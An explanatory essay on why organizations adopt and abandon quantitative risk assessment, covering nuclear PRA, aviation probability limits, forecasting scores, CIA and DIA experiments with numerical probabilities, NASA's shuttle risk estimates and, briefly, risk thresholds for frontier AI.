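# Why quantitative risk assessment keeps failing to take root in organizations

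## What quantitative risk assessment is and what it means for it to take root

Quantitative risk assessment is the practice of stating in numbers how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Engineers do this for reactors and aircraft, intelligence analysts for wars and coups, banks for their trading losses, and lately a few researchers for the most capable AI systems. Organizations have often paid for such numbers and then done little with them. There are important exceptions. Weather services have published chances of rain for decades, and US nuclear regulators routinely consult accident probabilities.

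In 2010, the American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where participants traded points on questions about world events and the prices served as probabilities. For example, if a contract pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by some date, and it sells for 60 cents, the traders put the chance at about 60%. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the market's funding ran out in 2020. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report interviews with 25 officials who knew the market or a sister project. One official put the number of finished intelligence estimates that had ever cited the market at 10 to 20.

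Samotin and colleagues treat the market as more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. A commentary, *Too soon to tell* (2019), disputes that comparison because the market's forecasters had volunteered, got clear feedback, and could revise their numbers, which an analyst answering an urgent request often cannot do. But even if the market was only about as good as the reports, its forecasts were used very little, with 10 to 20 citations for ten years of forecasting.

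### Three forms of the number

The usual starting point is a definition from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it happens? Each scenario gets a row with a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole table:

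R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence. A certainty of one death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone regards them as the same risk. To show the difference, an analyst sorts the rows by damage and adds up the probabilities starting from the worst. This produces a curve showing, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

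Critics of an early reactor study had complained that any such table omits the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a row for all other scenarios and giving it a probability, based on the evidence that none of them has happened yet. This row makes the gap visible, but its probability has less evidence behind it than any other in the table.

In engineering, the table takes the form of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, an introductory page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides the work into three levels. At the first level, analysts start with an event that disturbs the plant, use event trees to trace what happens as each safety system works or fails, and estimate how often each path ends in damage to the reactor core. These frequencies add up to the core damage frequency. The second level extends the analysis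 to releases of radioactivity, and the third to injuries and contaminated land.

The probability of each path is a product of conditional probabilities, p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), and much of the skill lies in estimating the last factor. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one, and each fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If floods or shared maintenance errors mean that the second pump fails half the time when the first does, both fail on 1 demand in 200. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, thinks the neglect of such dependencies may be the worst defect of risk analysis in words. Two engineers who call each pump's failure "unlikely" cannot work out from that how likely both pumps are to fail. Verbal probability terms also make it hard to compare risks that compete for the same budget. Paté-Cornell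 still accepts expert judgment in words for emergencies and for cases where the right precaution is obvious.

An intelligence forecast gives only one probability for one event by one date, and usually leaves the policymaker to judge the consequences. In Kaplan and Garrick's table, it supplies p but not x. With value at risk (VaR), a bank instead fixes the probability in advance, say 1 trading day in 100, and reports the loss that its portfolio should exceed only that often. This is a single point on the loss curve, so it doesn't show how large the loss could be on the worst day in a hundred.

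### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk estimate starts to matter to a decision when someone has settled beforehand how high is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm a risk threshold. Civil aviation has a well-known example in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the airplane, should have an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA accepts results within a factor of three of that figure. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at one in ten million for "hazardous" conditions and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

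The billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures of airplane systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in ten million for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred such failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

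10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure comes from a rough accident rate, a rough fraction and a round number of failure conditions. The FAA warns against reading it as a target for the accident rate. The agency has kept the figure because airplanes designed using it and the qualitative rules around it have proved acceptably safe in service.

Those qualitative rules generally allow no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, and a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The regulations also state the standard for catastrophic failures in words. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that the circular accompanies, added a definition of "extremely improbable" to the regulations. It requires that nobody anticipate such a failure during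 the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. Two manufacturers, Bombardier and Garmin, had wanted even the verbal definitions to stay in guidance, where the FAA could change them more easily. The one-in-a-billion figure remains in guidance, which does not have the force of law. The FAA also notes in the rule that "extremely remote" in two older sections of the regulations means what "extremely improbable" means today. On the current numerical scale, the limits for those two terms differ by a factor of a hundred.

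AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the company must add safeguards. Companies publish these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies under which they promise to assess and limit severe risks. A risk threshold for the same danger would limit the probability that somebody obtains such a weapon with the model's help. To convert a capability threshold into a risk threshold, an analyst has to know how many people want to make such a weapon, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

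Koessler and colleagues accept capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds because a company can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate harm. They still want companies to define the risk threshold first and use it to help set the capability threshold. For existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, they usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. They concede that this baseline becomes unclear once competitors' models are taken into account.

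### How to check a probability

A single forecast can almost never be judged right or wrong, because an event with a 70% chance of happening still has a 30% chance of not happening. Forecasts have to be checked in groups. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance happened, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gave, such as 20% or 90%.

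Calibration alone is cheap. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also gives credit for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared distance between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

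A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many questions. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, the lazy weather forecaster averages 0.21, and someone who knew each day's weather in advance would score 0. Overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes 70% and says so, she can expect 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

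These checks require events that happen fairly often, or at least many questions to forecast. A bank can compare its daily VaR with the actual result about 250 times a year. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours is much harder to check. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 3 million hours annually, so it would take 333 years to reach a billion. Over an engineer's 40-year career, the fleet flies 120 million hours. If a failure condition occurs at exactly the limit rate, the chance of seeing no such failure in those 40 years is e^(−0.12), or about 89%. If the engineer calculated that rate but the true rate is ten times higher, the chance of seeing none is still e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The Brier score doesn't help distinguish the two estimates, because both score almost exactly zero as long as no failure occurs.

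Pooling the experience of many operators shortens the wait, but people then disagree about what to count together. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, critics pointed out that PRA estimates for major reactor accidents were far below the rate calculated from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) completes a reply that George Apostolakis began while he was an NRC commissioner, out of concern that the critics' count was oversimplified. The comparison depends heavily on whether a Soviet reactor belongs in the same count as an American one, and three accidents are too few to settle that question.

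Kaplan and Garrick define probability in a way that applies to rare and one-time events as well as common ones. On their account, calling an event 63.2% likely means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. A manager who understands the number this way still has to decide whether to believe it. For a rare accident, belief has to rest on failure data for the components, on the model that joins them and, where data are lacking, on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. Anyone who wants a low number has some room to get one. Koessler and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of risk thresholds, because a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

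### Degrees of adoption

Whether a method has taken root depends on how an organization uses its numbers to make decisions. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds that inform a decision from thresholds that determine it, and a method's numbers can likewise be advisory or binding. Many organizations produce the numbers and show them to people, but don't use them in decisions at all.

| Use | What happens to the number | Signs an outsider can look for |
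|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | The organization displays it | Nobody has to consult it; decision records rarely cite it; nobody can name a decision it changed |
| Advisory | Decision-makers weigh it with other evidence | A rule or routine puts it in front of them; the records cite it; people who depart from it give reasons |
| Binding | It decides the outcome | Someone set the limit and the penalty in advance; crossing the limit stops the activity or costs money; only a formal exception gets around it |

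By these signs, the prediction market was symbolic or nearly so. In American reactor regulation, PRA is advisory by declared policy. Siu and colleagues write that its results are "not the sole basis" for the NRC's decisions. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is also advisory, though strongly so. A manufacturer may propose another way to show that its design complies, and meeting the number is not enough by itself. Licensing limits for rocket launches are closer to binding. Koessler and colleagues report that American launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and that a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000 later replaced them.

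Binding use is not necessarily the best outcome. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds only to inform decisions while estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. A fair test of taking root is therefore whether advisory or binding use continues after the people who introduced the method have moved on, so three years of use that depends on one official would not count.

Rejecting a method is different from restricting it. An organization rejects a method when it declines to use it, or drops it before it has had much influence. NASA began work on numerical safety goals for human spaceflight in 1969 but did not adopt them, according to a short history in the magazine Resources. An organization restricts a method after it has relied on the numbers and found where they are misleading. It continues to produce them but limits which decisions can be based on them, as bank supervisors did with banks'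 own risk models. Rejection can be temporary. The NRC's 1975 reactor study ended in withdrawal after a critical review, but by 1981 the agency was publishing a handbook on the method.

The prediction market fits neither description very well. According to Samotin and colleagues, no agency would stay responsible for getting the market's forecasts into intelligence reports, and the funding lapsed in 2020.

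## 1951–1986: The CIA and NASA try probabilities and drop them

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their highest-level joint report, on the chance that the Soviet Union and its allies would invade Yugoslavia. The estimate said that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had overseen the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

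Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. This was their office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the other 28 had the same problem.

The invasion did not happen. A 20% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.04 and an 80% forecast a score of 0.64 (lower is better), but nobody could score "serious possibility" because it wasn't a number.

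### Poets and mathematicians

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to fix the meanings of the words. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but gave this up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. On the second try they started from the numbers and kept five grades between certainty and impossibility:

| Chance | Give or take about | Phrase |
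|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | Certainty |
| 93% | 6 points | Almost certain |
| 75% | 12 points | Probable |
| 50% | 10 points | Chances about even |
| 30% | 10 points | Probably not |
| 7% | 5 points | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | – | Impossibility |

The ranges have small gaps between them. An analyst who thought something had a 15% chance had no phrase for it, because "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%. Kent himself also noticed that a reader who sees "improbable" may stop worrying about something grave, even though a 30% chance of it deserves attention. He and Foster took "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to save it for important matters whose odds nobody could judge, and never to put an adjective in front of it.

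Some colleagues liked the table. CIA officers showed it on slides at the war colleges, a few copies went up on office walls, and its keenest supporters wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or never looked at it. Kent called the most determined opponents, who attacked the whole idea, "poets," and he called people like himself "mathematicians." By his account, the poets thought that a writer on human affairs can convey only a general sense of things. One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. They also wanted to keep phrases like "may well," which let a writer hint at odds he could not defend if he had to state them.

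Kent had taken a side in this quarrel and admitted that he meant "poets" a little unkindly, but he conceded that many readers are poets too and miss careful distinctions. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. So most of the vocabulary needed definitions, though a printed table would help only the readers who consulted it.

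Kent thought that printing the table in every estimate would have been impractical even if the colleagues he called "poets" had not opposed it. Writers needed synonyms, and a chart listing them all would have exasperated readers. No drafter could tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase he had just written was against the rules. Other intelligence specialists also had their own scales, and photo interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable." Foster left early, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues.

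Kent also suspected a less respectable motive. He wrote that analysts look for expressions, such as "apparently" and "reportedly," that sound definite but absolve them of responsibility for a judgment or at least distance them from it. An analyst who told his customers that something was impossible to estimate could expect them to ask what he was paid for. Someone who has to answer, and will be blamed for a wrong answer, has a good reason to be vague. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes similar resistance among climate scientists and, occasionally, weather forecasters.

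Kent's efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail," according to an editor's note on a later reprint of his essay. But according to Marchio's history, *If the Weatherman Can* (2014), the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed Kent's table inside the covers of its estimates in the 1970s, and the scale that US intelligence officially uses today is adapted from it.

### Bayesian updating at the CIA

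Kent wanted numbers for conclusions that analysts had already reached by ordinary reasoning. From 1967, CIA researchers studied whether probability could do part of the reasoning as well. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1972 article by an analyst who took part, gives the rule in terms of odds:

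R = P × L

P is the odds of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and R is the odds after it. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, if an analyst thinks foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, seeing them move there doubles the analyst's odds that war is imminent.

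After setting the starting odds, the analyst judges only L, and a computer keeps the running total. Zlotnick saw two advantages in this. The analyst never has to defend an earlier opinion about whether war is coming, and some psychologists had found that people judge single pieces of evidence better than all the evidence together.

Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example from the Middle East. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days at 10%. Then the Israeli finance minister says on the radio that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks there is a 99% chance of such a remark if Israel is planning an attack, and an 80% chance if it is not.

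P = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

L = 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.2375

R = 0.111 × 1.2375 = 0.1375

Odds of 0.1375 to 1 are a probability of 0.1375 / 1.1375, or 12%, so the remark hardly matters by itself. But ten independent items of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1.2375¹⁰, or about 8.4, and raise the probability from 10% to 48%. Schweitzer considered it a strength of the method that many small items can outweigh a large one. It is also a danger, because if all ten items come from one speech, they are a single piece of evidence and the correct probability is still 12%.

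Zlotnick described a subtler case of the same problem. A large country threatens a small neighbor for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, an analyst who doubts an invasion has concluded that the large country is applying pressure just short of war. The troop movements fit that explanation almost as well as they fit an invasion, so L is close to 1 and the odds barely change, just when a warning would be most useful. Zlotnick also worried about reports that may be false. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never ship missiles to Cuba had a reason to disbelieve refugees who said they had seen some. He pointed out that these problems affect ordinary analysis just as much.

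The CIA tried the method on a current question in 1969, when several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that on August 30 six senior analysts put the chance of an attack in September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them and judged how likely each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. Bayes' theorem turned those judgments into a second estimate.

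No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian figure had always been lower than the intuitive one, and therefore closer to the truth. It had always been higher for the sixth, who had started at 85%. Fisk treated that analyst as an exception, but a later finding by Schweitzer could explain all six results more simply. Schweitzer found that the formal procedure pushes probabilities away from 50% faster than analysts' own judgment does. That effect alone would lower the figures of the five analysts who began below 50% and raise the sixth's, whether or not the method improved anyone's judgment. The trial had only one question and one outcome, so its results could not show which explanation was right.

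Fisk claimed, more modestly, that the method was useful as an accounting system. Before the trial, analysts who disagreed accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether they were right. The trial produced a record of their judgments. One analyst, for instance, had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

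In the mid-1970s the CIA's Office of Political Research began using the method regularly. It issued three series of reports, on the possibility of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between the Soviet Union and China, and a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Readers liked them, though Schweitzer suspected that they liked the brief format and the graphs more than the estimates. None of the attacks happened during the reporting periods, so the reports were right, but Schweitzer conceded that it was hard to know how well the method predicted until a war broke out. Zlotnick had foreseen this problem. The status quo usually continues in any given week, so a test of strategic warning has to run for a long time before it produces an informative case.

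The procedure was also too slow to use in a crisis, because gathering evidence, collecting ratings and printing took three days or more. The first reports printed participants' names next to their trend lines, and a few analysts cheated by adjusting their ratings when they disliked where their line was heading. The office removed the names from the main chart and gave the analysts a separate one for their signed hunches, which almost entirely solved the problem.

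Schweitzer expected most of the agency to go on working in the traditional way, with Bayesian reports as an occasional supplement.

### The Pentagon asks for percentages

The next push for numerical probabilities came from officials who used the intelligence. In January 1974 Henry Kissinger complained to a government commission that the agencies did not "give quantified probabilities whenever possible," and officials at the Defense Department pressed for them over the next two years. The most persistent was Robert Ellsworth, who became deputy secretary of defense. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who would soon take over the DIA, thought that if the weatherman could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

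In January 1976 the DIA began putting percentages on judgments in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. After the trial it surveyed 750 readers and got 128 replies. Most of those who replied favored the percentages, and few liked the letters. The views of the other 83% were largely unknown, but the DIA considered the results sufficient, and from July 1976 it put a percentage on every major judgment in its Defense Intelligence Notices, one of its main report series.

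Marchio finds that this continued at least until August 1977 and probably in some form for about two more years. No one has found a definite explanation in the archives for why it ended, but he thinks departures explain much of it. The White House committee where the complaints had been aired disappeared in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. Wilson's successor had earlier doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty were feasible or useful.

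The evidence on demand is mixed. A CIA study from April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, found that people were generally content with words like "probably," even though they knew that readers understood them differently. Nobody mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. But a year later, a White House budget office report noted that one of the Pentagon's policy offices had praised the DIA's numbers. Marchio's 2026 book, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, adds that the major military commands and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly liked them too. When the numbers faded out, some users were still satisfied with them, but they no longer had powerful sponsors.

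A DIA analyst from the period named two further problems, poor training and inconsistent tracking of whether judgments came true. The inconsistent tracking did more damage because skeptics said that percentages conveyed more precision than an analyst's hunch deserved, and a record of hits and misses would have been the obvious way to answer them. Training did improve, and by early 1979, 210 people had taken a course in statistical methods, 44 of them from the CIA. But one of the CIA graduates returned to his office and found no support for using what he had learned in political analysis.

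In 1982 a senior intelligence officer sent Kent's essay to a colleague with a note that the "poets", Kent's name for analysts who preferred words to numerical odds, seemed to be back on top. Numerical probabilities lasted longer in technical subjects than in politics. For example, a 1983 estimate of the Soviet space program defined "very low" as less than 10% and "very high" as more than 90%.

### Apollo's odds

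Early in Apollo, the NASA team that designed the overall system calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely from the Moon. With three astronauts to a crew, that meant ten lost crews for each one that returned, or a success rate of about 1 in 11. The team had assumed that every element would work at least as well as anything built before.

NASA's administrator feared that if the risk calculations became public, "the numbers could do irreparable harm," according to *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019), a paper by a NASA engineer. NASA canceled its work on probabilistic risk assessment and afterwards avoided numerical estimates of risk.

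Six crews then landed on the Moon, and all six came home. If each had had a 1 in 11 chance, the probability of six safe returns would have been about one in 1.8 million. The early figure was a badly wrong forecast of the missions that NASA flew. Jones argues that knowing the odds helped make it wrong, because that knowledge and the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during a launch pad test drove people to an extraordinary effort on reliability. Apollo's head of reliability and safety drew the opposite lesson, that "statistics don't count for anything" because care in design is what reduces risk. The six successes were consistent with both accounts, but NASA took the second into the shuttle program and did not adopt the numerical safety goals it had begun to draft in 1969.

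### One in 100,000

Congress was much less keen on the shuttle than it had been on Apollo, and NASA sold the program with promises of cheap and frequent flights. At one point its administrator spoke of 60 a year. At that rate, if 1 flight in 100 ended in disaster, NASA would lose a shuttle and its crew every 20 months on average. If 1 in 100,000 did, it would lose one about every 1,700 years, and only that level of risk suited the program NASA had promised.

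NASA still needed some numbers, for example to assess the danger of launching space probes with nuclear power sources on board. The physicist Richard Feynman looked into where these numbers came from while serving on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he quoted a 1985 NASA safety analysis. According to the analysis, the high success rate of crewed missions had led to a difference in philosophy, with uncrewed programs using numerical probabilities and crewed programs using engineering judgment.

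In practice, engineering judgment also produced numbers. Jones describes a contractor's study that put the failure rate of the shuttle's booster rockets at about 1 in 40. The NASA office that commissioned it decided to assume a much lower rate. An Air Force review complained that the office had assigned the risk levels arbitrarily, without quantitative justification.

| Who made the estimate | Risk estimated | Estimate |
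|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Booster failure | About 1 in 40 |
| NASA office that commissioned the study | Booster failure | 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000 |
| Air Force review | Booster failure | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's internal analysis | Booster failure | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | Loss of shuttle and crew | About 1 in 100 |
| Managers, according to Feynman | Loss of shuttle and crew | About 1 in 100,000 |

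Feynman concluded that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy." He also explained why experience could not have supported the managers' risk figure of 1 in 100,000. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was practically certain if the managers were right, but it still had a probability of 0.99²⁴, or 79%, if the true risk was 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio in favor of the managers' figure was therefore 1 / 0.79, or about 1.27, so the 24 safe flights were about as informative as the Israeli finance minister's remark.

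The details of those flights provided better evidence. Feynman pointed out that if the real risk is not so small, flights will show troubles and near failures long before a disaster, as the shuttle's did. Engineers had known for some years that hot gas could get past the rubber seals in the boosters, and the people who reviewed each flight beforehand had come to accept this as normal. One of those seals failed on Challenger. Even after the accident, NASA's chief engineer thought the true risk was about 1 in 100,000.

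His answer shows how NASA's reluctance differed from the one Kent had met. Kent's colleagues disliked any figure that people could later hold against them, but they had little stake in whether the odds for Yugoslavia were 20% or 80%. NASA's managers were willing to be quoted on an extremely precise figure, but they could not accept a high one because it threatened the program that employed them. Taking analysts' names off the chart, as the Office of Political Research did, helps when they are afraid of being held to a figure. Anonymity would have made no difference at NASA, since a figure of 1 in 40 was just as awkward for the program whoever had signed it. It mattered more there that somebody outside the program did the calculation, as the Air Force reviewers had.

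Neither motive applied to everyone. Some of the poets at the CIA sincerely thought that numbers misled readers, and NASA engineers had decent grounds after Apollo for distrusting computed risks.

Jones goes further and calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of both the Challenger disaster and the loss of Columbia in 2003. He argues that without explicitly calculating risk, NASA chose a design that put the crew beside the fuel tanks instead of above them and gave them no means of escape during launch. His claim seems too strong, because NASA had an estimate of 1 in 40 for the boosters and replaced it with one it preferred. It might well have done the same with an early estimate for the whole shuttle.

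After Challenger, NASA brought PRA back. The new assessments put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, as the working engineers had all along. By the time the program ended in 2011, shuttles had flown 135 times and two had been lost. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 39% with a risk of 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if the managers' figure had been right.

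The estimates came too late to change the shuttle's basic design, but they did affect the design of its successor. NASA came to regard a 1 in 100 risk as unacceptable and went back to a capsule on top of the rocket, with a system to pull the crew clear if a launch goes wrong.

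## 1957–1979: The Reactor Safety Study and its rejection

American nuclear regulators took up probabilistic risk assessment because they already had an alarming figure for the harm a reactor accident could do and wanted to estimate how likely such an accident was.

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, judged safety by the "maximum credible accident." As Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains, designers had to prepare a plant for every accident that experts considered credible, such as the loss of outside electricity. They could ignore a meteor strike as incredible. Nobody calculated where the line between the two lay. Distance gave extra protection. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed to keep the public away from a reactor up to a distance of

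miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

This came to 5 miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site in Washington State. A large power station of the 1970s, producing about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would have needed 17 miles, and no utility could have kept that much land empty near a big city.

In 1957 Congress was considering government insurance for reactor accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in a report known as WASH-740 that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts on the probability. Some refused to give a figure because they didn't want to encourage the idea that anyone could calculate one. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Wellock (2021) recounts that the AEC settled on "exceedingly low," around one in a million per reactor per year, and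 added that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted the 3,400 deaths for years. In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update, hoping for better news. But reactors had grown and contained more radioactive material, and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put this figure in context, the AEC sought estimates of how likely a major accident was. One contractor, working from very little operating experience, could conclude only that one would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That would allow up to two accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which relied heavily on judgment, ranged from one accident in 100 million reactor-years to one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff considered these estimates useless, and the agency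 did not publish the update.

Until 1966 the AEC could still argue that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the reactor. That year, experts reviewing large new reactors in Illinois and New York realized that the molten core of such a large reactor might melt through its steel vessel and breach the containment as well. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that the industry could no longer argue that a disaster was impossible and had to argue that it was sufficiently improbable.

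Experts disagreed sharply about how likely a reactor's automatic shutdown system was to fail when needed. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, warned that it might fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Each reactor had trouble requiring a shutdown about once a year, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure a year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense." Epler had allowed for a single fault disabling all the system's redundant parts at once. In West Germany, a manufacturing defect had already done this to a reactor's shutdown relays.

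### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Another example is a flood or a repeated maintenance error that stops two pumps at once. The effect of such failures on a risk estimate is easiest to see in the two kinds of diagram analysts use.

An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which may work or fail. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event times the probability of each branch along it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the plant has an emergency pump and a backup pump, each of which fails 1 time in 100.

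| Path after the pipe breaks | Yearly frequency if the pumps fail independently | Yearly frequency if the backup fails in a tenth of the cases where the emergency pump does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pump works | 0.001 × 0.99, about 1 in 1,000 | The same |
| Emergency pump fails, backup works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99, about 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9, about 1 in 110,000 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1 million |

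The dependence makes a meltdown ten times as likely, although someone who tested either pump by itself would notice no difference.

A fault tree supplies the branch probabilities. The analyst starts from a failure, such as "the emergency pump delivers no water," and works backward to its possible causes, joining them with gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities (a good approximation when they are small). At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided the causes are independent. For example, the pump might fail because its motor breaks (5 times in 1,000), a valve sticks (4 in 1,000) or its electrical supply fails (1 in 1,000). The probability that the pump fails is then about 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100.

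Now suppose that the backup has its own motor and valve but uses the same electrical supply. The supply causes a tenth of the emergency pump's failures, and each time it also stops the backup. The backup therefore fails in about a tenth of the cases where the emergency pump does, and the correct estimate is one meltdown in a million years. An analyst who draws both fault trees in enough detail will notice the shared supply. A shared maintenance crew, or a fire that nobody thought to include, is much harder to notice.

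Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program, and NASA and the nuclear industry adopted them. At first nuclear engineers used them mainly to compare designs, because the data were too poor to support an overall probability.

### One in 20,000

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study. The courts and the new Environmental Protection Agency were also pressing the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews. In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the work. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision.

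People at the AEC wanted different things from the study. The agency's general manager hoped it would bury WASH-740. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, resisted any new calculation of deaths until he had seen convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said in January 1973. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool that could settle technical disputes like the one over shutdown failures. Rasmussen won the commissioners over in May 1973 with a rough estimate that the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million. According to Wellock, Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work by then.

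About 60 people, plus consultants, spent three years and $4 million on the study. They analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. They had planned to rely on fault trees, but found them poorly suited to tracing how a plant's safety systems affect one another. Instead, they used event trees to lay out the accidents and fault trees to estimate the probabilities.

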